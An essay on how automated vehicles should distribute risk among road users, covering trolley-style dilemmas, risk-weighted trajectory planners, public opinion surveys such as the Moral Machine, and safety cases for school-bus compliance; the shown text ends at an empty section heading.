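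## Ethical arguments about how a vehicle should share out risk

Philosophers first studied who should bear a vehicle's risk by imagining crashes in which the vehicle is certain to hurt somebody. Much of the later work concerns ordinary driving.

### The tunnel problem

The philosopher Jason Millar described one such crash in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). An automated car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

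Millar adapted this dilemma from the trolley problem. In Philippa Foot's original case, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, later put similar choices about cars to millions of people.

Millar was mainly interested in who should decide. Doctors don't impose chemotherapy on a patient who refuses it, and Millar argues that a company shouldn't impose a decision about a passenger's death either. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes the resulting proposal as letting buyers choose their own "ethics settings". The medical comparison works well for a passenger who would rather die than kill a child. It is much weaker for a passenger who chooses the opposite, because that choice endangers a child who has no say in it, whereas a patient who refuses treatment endangers only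 themselves.

### What a dilemma can show

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, makes the best case for studying trolley problems. Keeling argues that they can be useful even if no vehicle ever faces one, just as the ideal gas law is useful although no gas is ideal. Philosophers can change one feature of a simplified case at a time and see whether the right answer changes.

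Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated vehicle brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill one person and save the rest. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, which suggests that there is a moral difference between killing people and letting them die. A planner that only adds up expected injuries would not account for that difference.

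Keeling intends the dilemmas to help designers work out what matters before they decide how to build it into a vehicle. Keeling doesn't propose programming vehicles with a list of solved dilemmas, and accepts that this would assume knowledge the vehicles won't have.

### Why ordinary driving is different

Keeling was answering several critics, including the transport researcher Noah Goodall. One of their main objections is that outcomes are certain in the tunnel problem but not in real driving, where a vehicle may be 90% sure that a shape is a pedestrian and estimate a 70% chance that she will step into the road. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, critically examine the comparison with trolley cases and hold that reasoning about risks is different in kind from choosing between known outcomes.

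Keeling replies that a vehicle weighing uncertain outcomes still needs a value for each one, and that dilemmas help to set those values. This is a good answer, but people may also care about how the risk is shared, for instance whether one person faces all the danger or four people each face a little. Dilemmas in which everyone's fate is certain can't reveal much about that.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a more practical objection, which Keeling also discusses. A car moving slowly enough to make a considered choice can usually stop, while a car moving too fast to stop may not have enough control to choose whom it hits. With a half-second response and hard braking at 8 m/s², a car at 20 mph stops in under 10 metres. At 60 mph it needs nearly 60 metres, and a sharp swerve at that speed could send it in an unpredictable direction.

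Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction" from the hard questions that arise at every crosswalk. Unlike a driver who swerves in a fraction of a second, a company decides in advance how much clearance its vehicles give cyclists, and the whole fleet then repeats that decision every day. A difference too small to notice on one trip can therefore injure people over a year. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, add that some of these decisions are made well before any driving, such as the choice to fit a cheaper sensor when a more expensive one would substantially improve the vehicle's decisions.

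Because such settings affect everyone on the road, Himmelreich regards them as a political matter that needs a compromise between people with different values. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the result but doesn't think acceptance is enough, since a majority could agree on an immoral rule.

### Braking as the default

Several authors think the vehicle should simply brake. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that the best emergency stop is the best response to all of these imagined cases. Part of the reason is that tyres have limited grip. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total, a car turning at 5 m/s² has only about 6.2 m/s² left for braking, so it hits whatever it fails to avoid at a higher speed.

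Lawlor (2022) similarly argues on moral grounds that a vehicle shouldn't swerve to avoid someone in its path if that would endanger other people, and that this holds even if a bystander in the trolley problem ought to divert the trolley. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also favours braking as the default, partly because current systems can't always tell how many people are in front of them, so a vehicle that swerves to save the larger group may have miscounted.

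This rule is persuasive for emergencies because it is predictable and doesn't require the vehicle to compare victims. But it doesn't cover how fast the car should have been approaching the tunnel, or how much room it should give a cyclist when nobody is in immediate danger. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that vehicles distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not anyone intends it, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't get rid of the problem.

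### Passing a cyclist

The alternative is to apply ethics to risk. In this approach, a person's risk from a manoeuvre is:

risk = probability of a collision × severity of the harm to that person

Severity runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible injury. If a manoeuvre has a 20-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist and the severity would be 0.6, the cyclist's risk is the product of the two, 12 millionths.

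Suppose a taxi with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist while a car carrying two people approaches in the other lane. On path A, the taxi stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. On path B, it moves out, which protects the cyclist but creates a small chance of a head-on crash.

| Risk, in millionths | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 3 |
| Taxi passenger | 0.1 | 4 |
| Each person in the oncoming car | 0 | 4 |
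| Total | 12.1 | 15 |
| Highest individual risk | 12 | 4 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses path A, because its total is 12.1, compared with 15 for path B. A planner that protects the worst-off person chooses path B, because nobody on it has a risk above 4.

Choosing path A means assuming that risks to different people can be added together, and that it doesn't matter if nearly all of the risk falls on one of them. The choice also depends on how many people are in the oncoming car. With only one, the total for path B would be 11 and the taxi would move out.

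Choosing B assumes that a reduction in the highest risk is worth any increase in the others, provided nobody ends up worse off than the cyclist was. If the oncoming vehicle were a bus with 50 people on board, each with a risk of 4, the total for path B would be 207, but a planner that minimised only the highest individual risk would still choose it.

### A planner that weighs several principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that combines these principles. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every detected road user. It then groups the paths by whether they are physically possible, avoid a collision and stay below a maximum acceptable risk. From the best available group, it chooses the path with the lowest value on its cost function, and it repeats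 the process a moment later.

A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain the prediction is, and the planner uses this to calculate the probability of a collision. To estimate severity, the researchers fitted a model to American crash data, using the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle between them and the point of impact. Mass explains much of a cyclist's disadvantage. If a 1,800-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes about 20 times as much as the car's. The researchers deliberately left age, gender and other personal characteristics out of the model.

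The ethical part of the cost is:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility discount

Average risk is total risk divided by the number of people. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, which is about 6.0 for path A and 0.5 for path B. If these were the only two terms, the planner would choose path B unless average risk had more than about 88% of the weight.

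The worst-harm term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off, but it works differently from the rule in the cyclist example. It depends only on how badly someone could be hurt, not on how likely that is. Suppose a head-on crash would have a severity of 0.8 for the people in both cars and 0.6 for the cyclist. The worst harm is then greater on path B, so this term favours path A, which leaves the cyclist with the highest risk.

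The responsibility discount gives less weight to risks that people bring on themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of vehicles that they know will stop. They also give all motor vehicles a small share of responsibility because of their mass, which benefits cyclists and pedestrians. The discount is the least convincing part of the design, because a planner that ignores age must apply it to a child who runs into the road outside a school just as it would to a reckless adult.

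When an acceptable path exists, the planner adds costs for comfort and lost time. Otherwise, it considers risk alone.

### What happened in 2,000 simulations

The researchers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. With equal weights, it exposed pedestrians and cyclists to less risk than a "selfish" planner that considered only its own vehicle, but they suffered about the same harm in the simulated crashes.

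In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) repeated the comparison with weights from a survey of 247 people: 53% for average risk, 35% for worst harm and 12% for inequality. The table adds up the severity of all injuries in the 2,000 scenarios, so a total of 1 is equivalent to one worst-possible injury.

| Planner | Own vehicle | Other motor vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
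|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. It increased harm to the automated vehicle's occupants by only 6%, but increased harm to people in other motor vehicles by about a third. It protected cyclists partly by shifting harm to drivers who had no connection with the automated vehicle.

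The combined planner did almost exactly as well as the one based only on average risk. Their results for pedestrians and cyclists differ by 0.08, less than a tenth of one worst-possible injury. The simulations are therefore much better evidence for considering other people's risk than for this mixture of principles. The planner based only on worst harm was meant to help the worst-off, but it hurt pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish one did. A likely reason is that it gave a severe but very unlikely crash the same weight as a likely one.

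The maximum acceptable risk seems more useful. In one example, a vehicle on a rural road is behind a slow scooter, with heavy oncoming traffic. It pulls out to overtake if there is no limit, but stays behind if the limit is one in ten million. The same limit would rule out both path A and path B, so the taxi would wait behind the cyclist. Of the limits Geisslinger tried across the 2,000 scenarios, one in a hundred thousand worked best, cutting the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit did slightly worse, possibly because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths and wouldn't brake for a vehicle that slowed down.

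Nobody in that traffic reacted to the vehicle, which seriously limits all these results. The researchers couldn't test the responsibility discount, and a car could slowly drive into the back of the vehicle, which few real drivers would do. The totals also come from a small number of crashes. The planner can't protect anyone its sensors miss, and research detectors miss children more often than adults.

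Another weakness is that the planner measures a person's exposure by their highest risk at any one moment on the path, so four seconds beside a cyclist can count the same as half a second. This avoids counting one possible collision many times, but it may underestimate the danger of a long, slow pass.

### Who should bear the risk

Suppose the four people in the cyclist example had to agree on a rule before they knew which of them would be on the bicycle. Their average risk would be about 3.0 on path A and 3.75 on path B, so each would have a selfish reason to prefer A. This is probably the best argument for minimising total harm. That rule counts everyone equally, and choosing any other means knowingly accepting more injuries.

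Real people know which side they are usually on, though, and someone who cycles to work every day would lose out each time a vehicle chose path A. Minimising harm can also penalise people for being careful, because a vehicle that had to hit one of two motorcyclists would aim for the one wearing a helmet.

People who put equality first have a strong objection to path A, because the cyclist bears 120 times the passenger's risk and gains nothing from the passenger's quicker journey. But equality can't be the only aim, because a path that gave all four people a risk of 12 would be perfectly equal and worse than either A or B. The planner that considered only inequality had a similar problem. It protected pedestrians and cyclists best but caused 36% more total harm than the planner that minimised average risk.

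On a view based on rights and traffic duties, both paths are wrong. The people in the oncoming car are in their own lane and are entitled to rely on others to stay out of it. The cyclist is entitled to a safe amount of room. The taxi has no comparable right to get past, so it should wait, whatever the totals. Rights also explain why some ways of saving lives seem wrong. Hölzer discusses a case from a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair in which an empty car with failed brakes is about to hit five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer an occupied microcar into its path, which would kill the occupant. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that this is impermissible, even though one person would die instead of five.

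Duties are less helpful when every option is lawful, as on the school street where 25 mph was within the limit. A strict ranking of duties can also produce bad driving because it ignores probability. If a vehicle had to avoid hitting other cars whenever it could, it might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a crash, even though braking would have made the crash minor.

Who created the danger also seems relevant. A pedestrian on a pavement puts almost nobody at risk, whereas the taxi company puts a heavy vehicle on the road and its passenger benefits from the trip. On this view, the taxi's occupants should accept some extra risk before passing any on to bystanders. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, considers whether a vehicle should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. But responsibility comes in degrees. The passenger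 didn't choose the taxi's speed, and the two people in the oncoming car also brought a heavy vehicle onto the road.

### German and European guidance

A commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated driving in 2017. Under these rules, human life comes before property and animals, and designers should prevent critical situations from arising. In an unavoidable accident, a vehicle must not choose between people by age, gender or physical condition. The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

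Those last two positions are hard to reconcile. People usually try by distinguishing a policy that lowers everyone's risk in advance from a decision to sacrifice a particular person. This distinction works for automatic braking, which helps almost everybody, but less well for a policy of always choosing path A, because everyone knows in advance that cyclists will be the ones who get hurt.

The German rules also forbid people who help create the risks of mobility from sacrificing those who don't. This protects a pedestrian on the pavement from a car that swerves to save its passenger, but it doesn't clearly settle the choice between a cyclist and an oncoming driver, because both are taking part in traffic.

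An expert group appointed by the European Commission made 20 recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk, which it says shared ethical principles should guide. It also wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. That goal is more useful to an engineer than a ban on comparing victims, because it applies to every overtaking manoeuvre. But the group doesn't specify how to weight the risks to different road users. Geisslinger and colleagues don't either, and they think society should agree on the weights. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, propose justifying such choices in a structured assurance case.

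### Following human reasons

A vehicle could satisfy any of these principles and still drive in a way that makes no sense to the people around it. Suppose the taxi is behind a cyclist on an empty road with a solid centre line. If it never crosses the line, it will either squeeze past the cyclist or crawl behind for a mile. The line is there to prevent head-on crashes, which are hardly a risk when the road ahead is clearly empty, but the cyclist still has reason to want more room.

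Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, develops the idea of meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The vehicle's behaviour must follow the relevant human reasons, which philosophers call tracking, and responsibility for the outcome must be traceable to a person. Suryana interviewed experts about manoeuvre planning and used overtaking a cyclist as a case study. The experts' reasons depended heavily on context, and several often applied at once.

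Suryana then put such reasons into a form software can use. Alongside the existing planner, an extra layer scores each possible path by how well it serves the reasons of the people involved. An investigator could see from these scores that a path served the passenger well and the cyclist badly, which a single total of expected harm would not reveal. Simulator experiments with human drivers suggested that recorded behaviour can show some aspects of tracking, but it could not show whether responsibility was traceable.

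The approach still requires somebody to decide whose reasons count and how much. A passenger's wish to arrive on time and a cyclist's fear of a close pass are both human reasons, and listing them shows the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

### Can fewer deaths excuse bad driving?

The argument for judging a fleet by its net effect rests on the lives it could save. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, notes wide agreement that automated vehicles can be expected to reduce deaths and injuries significantly. If they do, keeping them off the road because they sometimes drive badly means accepting more deaths from human drivers, who also drive badly. Those deaths matter just as much even though nobody can name the people who would die.

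Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a vehicle should do more than lower total risk. It should also avoid negligent driving, have no unreasonably dangerous features and not transfer risk to other people. A human driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't escape blame by pointing to 20 years without a crash, and it isn't obvious why a company should be able to excuse negligent driving by pointing to its fleet's overall record.

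A separate problem is that automated driving could reduce total harm while shifting risk from vehicle occupants to people outside. Suppose human driving in a city kills 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians over some period, and an automated fleet would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but ten more pedestrians would die. Hölzer makes the same point about a system with fewer crashes overall.

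One reply is that most people both walk and ride in cars, so they could gain overall even if walking became more dangerous. That is reasonable for someone who divides their time evenly, but it hardly applies to a person who can't afford a car and walks everywhere. Another reply is that a ban would save those ten pedestrians but lead to the deaths of 50 people in vehicles, which is a very large loss to accept for the sake of fairness. If those were the only two options, the ban would be hard to defend.

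A fleet's owner could slow the vehicles down near pedestrians and keep most of the fleet's benefit. A good safety record is relevant mainly to whether the fleet should operate at all, and less relevant to whether its owner may leave a known fault in place.

Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injury crashes gives no sign that the company has made its passengers safer by endangering people on foot. That is a strong reason to let the fleet drive, but it does little to excuse passing stopped school buses in Austin. That conduct should be compared with parking the fleet during the school run, as the school district had asked. Doing so would have kept nearly all of the safety benefit and removed most of the danger to those children.

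## Surveys and experiments on what people find acceptable

Geisslinger and colleagues want society to decide how a planner should weigh one person's risk against another's. Since about 2015, psychologists have asked the public about such choices, mostly by describing crashes in which someone is certain to die.

### The Moral Machine

The largest of these studies was an online game, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Players see two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and click on the one they prefer. In one example, a car with failed brakes can carry straight on and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. After 13 crashes, players get a summary of whom they tended to spare and can share it with friends, which probably helped the game spread. The game went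 online in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than two million people took part, according to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018).

The people in the crashes varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some potential victims were pets. The game also varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the car had to swerve to save a given group. The game combined these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered, averaged over the others.

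Players most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When choosing between the young and the old, they spared the young roughly three times out of four, or 49 percentage points more often than the old. They had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players each and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster is mainly Latin America, plus France and some territories France has influenced. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed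 illegally. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would therefore have to give jaywalkers less protection in some countries than in others.

Collecting forty million decisions makes random error tiny, but it doesn't correct for bias in who chose to play. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that players selected themselves, and they warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word. Everyone's age and fate are also certain in the game, whereas a real vehicle has to detect a child before it can give her priority.

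### Adding a third option

Players of the Moral Machine could not choose to treat everyone the same. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this made players seem to prefer unequal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, using samples that roughly matched each population. About half had to choose which group a self-driving car should kill, and their answers closely matched those from the game. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose saved the women, while 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

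The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had made equality look too attractive. The first two options mentioned killing and the third, equality, didn't, although it could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. This objection is reasonable, and support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions when Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second survey. Still, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore social status. Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who were obeying the law.

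The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment. These players still clearly favoured the young. Their choices in the game had also favoured people of high status, but on the sliders they mostly wanted rich and poor treated equally. The sliders started near each player's earlier choices instead of in the middle, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

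Both sets of data suggest that most people don't want a car to pick its victims by sex, fitness or status. The results differ on age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted children and elderly people treated equally.

Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat people equally in practice by ignoring personal features or failing to detect them. This keeps those features out of the choice of whom to hit, but it doesn't guarantee equal protection. A planner with no information about age will still endanger children more if its perception system misses them more often than adults.

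### Cars that people approve of but don't want to buy

Even when people agree on what a car should do, they may not want to ride in it. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys with about 1,900 Americans. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% supported the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

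In the third survey, people imagined themselves in the car with somebody else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy it. On a scale up to 100, the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. The car that would sacrifice its passengers got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

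Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, yet each buyer is tempted to choose one that protects its own passengers first. Governments often solve such problems through regulation, but the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

The researchers worry that a rule meant to save lives could cause deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule requiring them to sacrifice passengers would prevent another five. If the rule deterred even 1% of buyers, about ten more people would die each year, while the rule would save about five. The argument is convincing if dilemmas are as rare as most people think. It is weaker as a defence of cars that favour their passengers in ordinary traffic, where small changes in how much room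 a car leaves affect cyclists every day.

The gap between approving and buying appeared in three of the six surveys, each with different questions, so it is unlikely to result from the wording of one question. But the same team ran all the surveys and recruited respondents from the same online marketplace in 2015, when almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car. Saying they wouldn't buy an imaginary product also had no consequences for respondents. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that these attitudes might not last.

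Robotaxis change the dilemma because passengers don't buy the car. Someone booking a ride is unlikely to check how the planner weighs a passenger's safety against a cyclist's, so a fair policy may deter fewer customers than the surveys suggest. The operator still has a reason to favour passengers, since they pay the fares.

### How safe people say a car must be

Passengers have to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough to ride in, though most will never face a dilemma in one. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 4,566 Americans about this in three studies. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The researchers contrast this with an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that introducing cars this safe instead of waiting for nearly perfect ones would save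 hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

One proposed explanation is overconfidence. The median respondent in the first study thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. This could be partly true, because if a few drunk or reckless drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people are safer than the average. The second study avoided that problem by having people rank themselves against other drivers, since only half of drivers can be safer than the median. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People who ranked themselves higher also demanded more from a self-driving car.

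The other explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs as well as a person. On average, people in the third study wanted a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human taxi driver to be safer than only 68%.

The third study also tested whether overconfidence was causing the high demands. Half of the participants learned that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Their average self-ranking was 61, compared with 73 for the others. They became less demanding of human taxi drivers but stayed about as demanding of self-driving cars. Overconfidence may therefore contribute to the high demands, but this result counts against it as the main reason. The earlier link between self-ranking and demands may be partly due to some people choosing high numbers on any slider.

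The remaining difference may not be a mistake, although the word "aversion" makes it sound like one. A passenger might reasonably doubt a safety figure for a new technology more than one for a taxi driver. People also seem to mind being hurt by something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the second was safer overall.

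A company that advertises its cars as safe may face a similar reaction after a crash. AAA found that 63% of Americans were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car in October 2017, and 73% in April 2018, the month after the Tempe crash. The timing is consistent with the crash having contributed to the increase, but two polls can't show how much of it was due to the crash.

### Attitudes in 2025 and 2026

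Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes is far larger than the 10% reduction that few people accepted, but most Americans are still reluctant to ride in a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

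Among people who had ridden in a driverless car, that last figure was 40%, compared with 5% among those who hadn't. Riding in one probably wins some people over, but enthusiasts are also more likely to try one early. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after their first ride. This survey also included only around 250 riders.

Living near a large robotaxi service doesn't seem to be enough to convince most people that robotaxis are safe. Most residents of Los Angeles County remained sceptical of their safety in a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

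The trend over time depends on the survey. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61% of American drivers in an AAA survey were nervous about riding in a self-driving car in January 2025, down from 66% a year earlier. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with fully automated trains rose. The second survey included only licensed drivers who already knew something about vehicle automation, so ignorance of the technology does not fully explain the fall in comfort with robotaxis.

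Some discomfort with driverless cars comes from concerns that better driving wouldn't resolve, such as job losses. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains and metros?* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they feared job losses most. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with such cars, even though they tend to expect them to become as safe as human-driven ones.

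In an April 2026 DHM Research survey of 666 American adults, Neiss found that people were most comfortable with driverless cars in areas with low speed limits and least comfortable with them in snow or ice. An operator could use this finding when choosing an operational design domain. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies, which suggests that people can want more regulation without opposing the vehicles.

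### From clicking to driving

People may choose differently when they have to steer than when they have time to read a description. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put participants in a virtual car with human-like figures of different ages, in groups of different sizes, in its way. Participants generally steered to save as many figures as possible, and features other than number had only a limited influence.

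The result matches the Moral Machine's preference for saving more people but gives much less support to choosing by age, which was one of the strongest preferences in the game. Drivers may have cared less about age when they had to act, or may have noticed it less than a player who can study two labelled pictures. It is also unclear which result a designer should follow, because the drivers were reacting under pressure, whereas a company has months to decide what its software should do.

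Virtual reality makes a dilemma more vivid, but participants must still choose whom the car hits. Ordinary driving offers more choices, such as slowing down or waiting. Bigman and Gray's results show how much an extra option can change people's answers, so a survey that offers only a close pass or a swerve into oncoming traffic will reveal little about how people want a taxi to treat a cyclist.

Much less of this research deals with such everyday choices. A useful experiment would have the same person experience a taxi passing a cyclist, first as the passenger and then as the cyclist, with speed and clearance varied between runs. If most people accepted one metre of clearance as passengers but wanted a metre and a half as cyclists, the designer would know the size of the disagreement and could test whether a slower pass narrows it. Participants could judge yielding in the same way, by rating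 how long the taxi waits and how hard other people have to brake.

Cyclists might accept less room in a simulator than on the road, because a screen doesn't reproduce the rush of air from a passing car. Comfort can also be a poor guide to danger. Passengers may feel safe at 25 mph beside a line of parked cars because they can't see the child who is about to run out. A study of speeding past the school would need to tell participants about that risk, or their answers would mostly reflect their failure to notice it.

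### Using public preferences in design

The best argument for consulting the public is that automated vehicles impose risks on people who never agreed to them. A pedestrian can refuse to ride in a robotaxi but can't easily avoid walking near one. Engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger that pedestrian should accept for a passenger's convenience. People outside the car may also know things its designers don't, such as how close a car can get before a cyclist wobbles.

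Awad and colleagues add a practical reason to study public opinion. Even if ethicists agreed on the right rules, their work would achieve little if the public found the rules intolerable and refused to use the cars. The German rules against choosing victims by age, for example, may be correct, but a company that follows them should expect outrage if its car spares an adult and kills a child. The company would need to be able to explain its policy before that happens.

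Majority support does not make a choice right. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forced people to choose between Black and white victims. The results might well show a racial bias, which no decent manufacturer would build into a car. A survey can also record a prejudice that its own respondents would reject. The Moral Machine's players favoured people of high status, but not when they could say directly what they wanted.

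Voting also works badly for people who are usually in the minority. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in a survey cycle regularly, and 60% of the other 950 want taxis to pass bicycles closely to save time. Close passes would get 570 votes, a 57% majority, even if all the cyclists, who would bear nearly all of the danger, voted against them.

Public preferences have the most authority when someone must choose between several defensible policies. Geisslinger used survey responses in this way to set a planner's weights. The weights made little difference in simulation, so the survey mainly helped to justify them without relying on the researchers' own preferences. But its 247 respondents can't represent all road users, and few of them could have predicted how the weights would affect a cyclist.

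It would be better to show people the consequences and ask again. On the school street, a developer could show parents, passengers and cyclists how little time the taxi saves by driving at 25 mph instead of 15, and how much more distance it needs to stop. If parents then objected to 25 mph, the developer would learn about the problem before a crash. If passengers outvoted them, the developer would still have to justify putting the children in more danger.

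## Safety cases and the legal tests they must meet

A developer that sends its taxis past a school at 25 mph has to justify that choice, normally in a safety case. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the vehicle stays stopped for a school bus with active signals". Evidence consists of trustworthy facts, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

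The reasoning in a safety case needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. For example, a planner might behave correctly around 10,000 simulated school buses. If the simulator gave it data on whether each bus's lights were flashing, the results do not show whether the cameras can detect the lights.

So a good safety case also records its assumptions and doubts. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, for example that the bus's lights work. A doubt is a reason the claim might be false despite the evidence, for example that every test took place in good weather. Engineers can respond to a doubt by collecting more evidence, changing the design, or openly accepting it as a remaining risk.

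### A safety case for the school bus

The claim about the school bus is too broad to test directly, so engineers would divide it into parts that need different evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence needed | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception recognises the bus and its signals in time | Miss rates for real buses by distance, angle and light | The signals work | Traffic may hide the stop arm |
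| The planner stops the vehicle and keeps it stopped | Closed-loop tests of every release, including conflicts with other driving rules | The world model is correct | A change elsewhere in the software may affect the planner |
| Remote assistance cannot send the vehicle past the bus | Agents' error rates and response times on recorded clips | Agents have a current image | Two agents may misread the same poor image |
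| Field monitoring finds any violations | Human review of randomly chosen encounters | The records include every encounter | The software may not log a bus it failed to recognise |

The phrase "in time" needs a numerical definition. A vehicle at 35 mph that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 38 metres to stop, so the important miss rate is the one for buses at least that far away. To address the doubt about monitoring, the company could compare its vehicles' positions with the school district's bus routes, which would reveal encounters that the software never registered.

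Dividing the claim into parts shows how a vehicle can keep passing buses illegally after a successful repair. Suppose perception fails in one encounter in 10,000 and the planner fails in one in 20,000. The vehicle also asks for help in one encounter in 50, and an agent wrongly tells it to proceed in one of every 200 requests, which adds another failure per 10,000 encounters. Together, these failures cause about one violation every 4,000 encounters. If engineers then eliminate the planner's failures, the rate falls only to one in 5,000.

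Field data can test the total violation rate. It takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that violations occur less than once in 10,000 encounters. If one violation occurs, the required number rises to about 47,000.

### What an incident after the fix undermines

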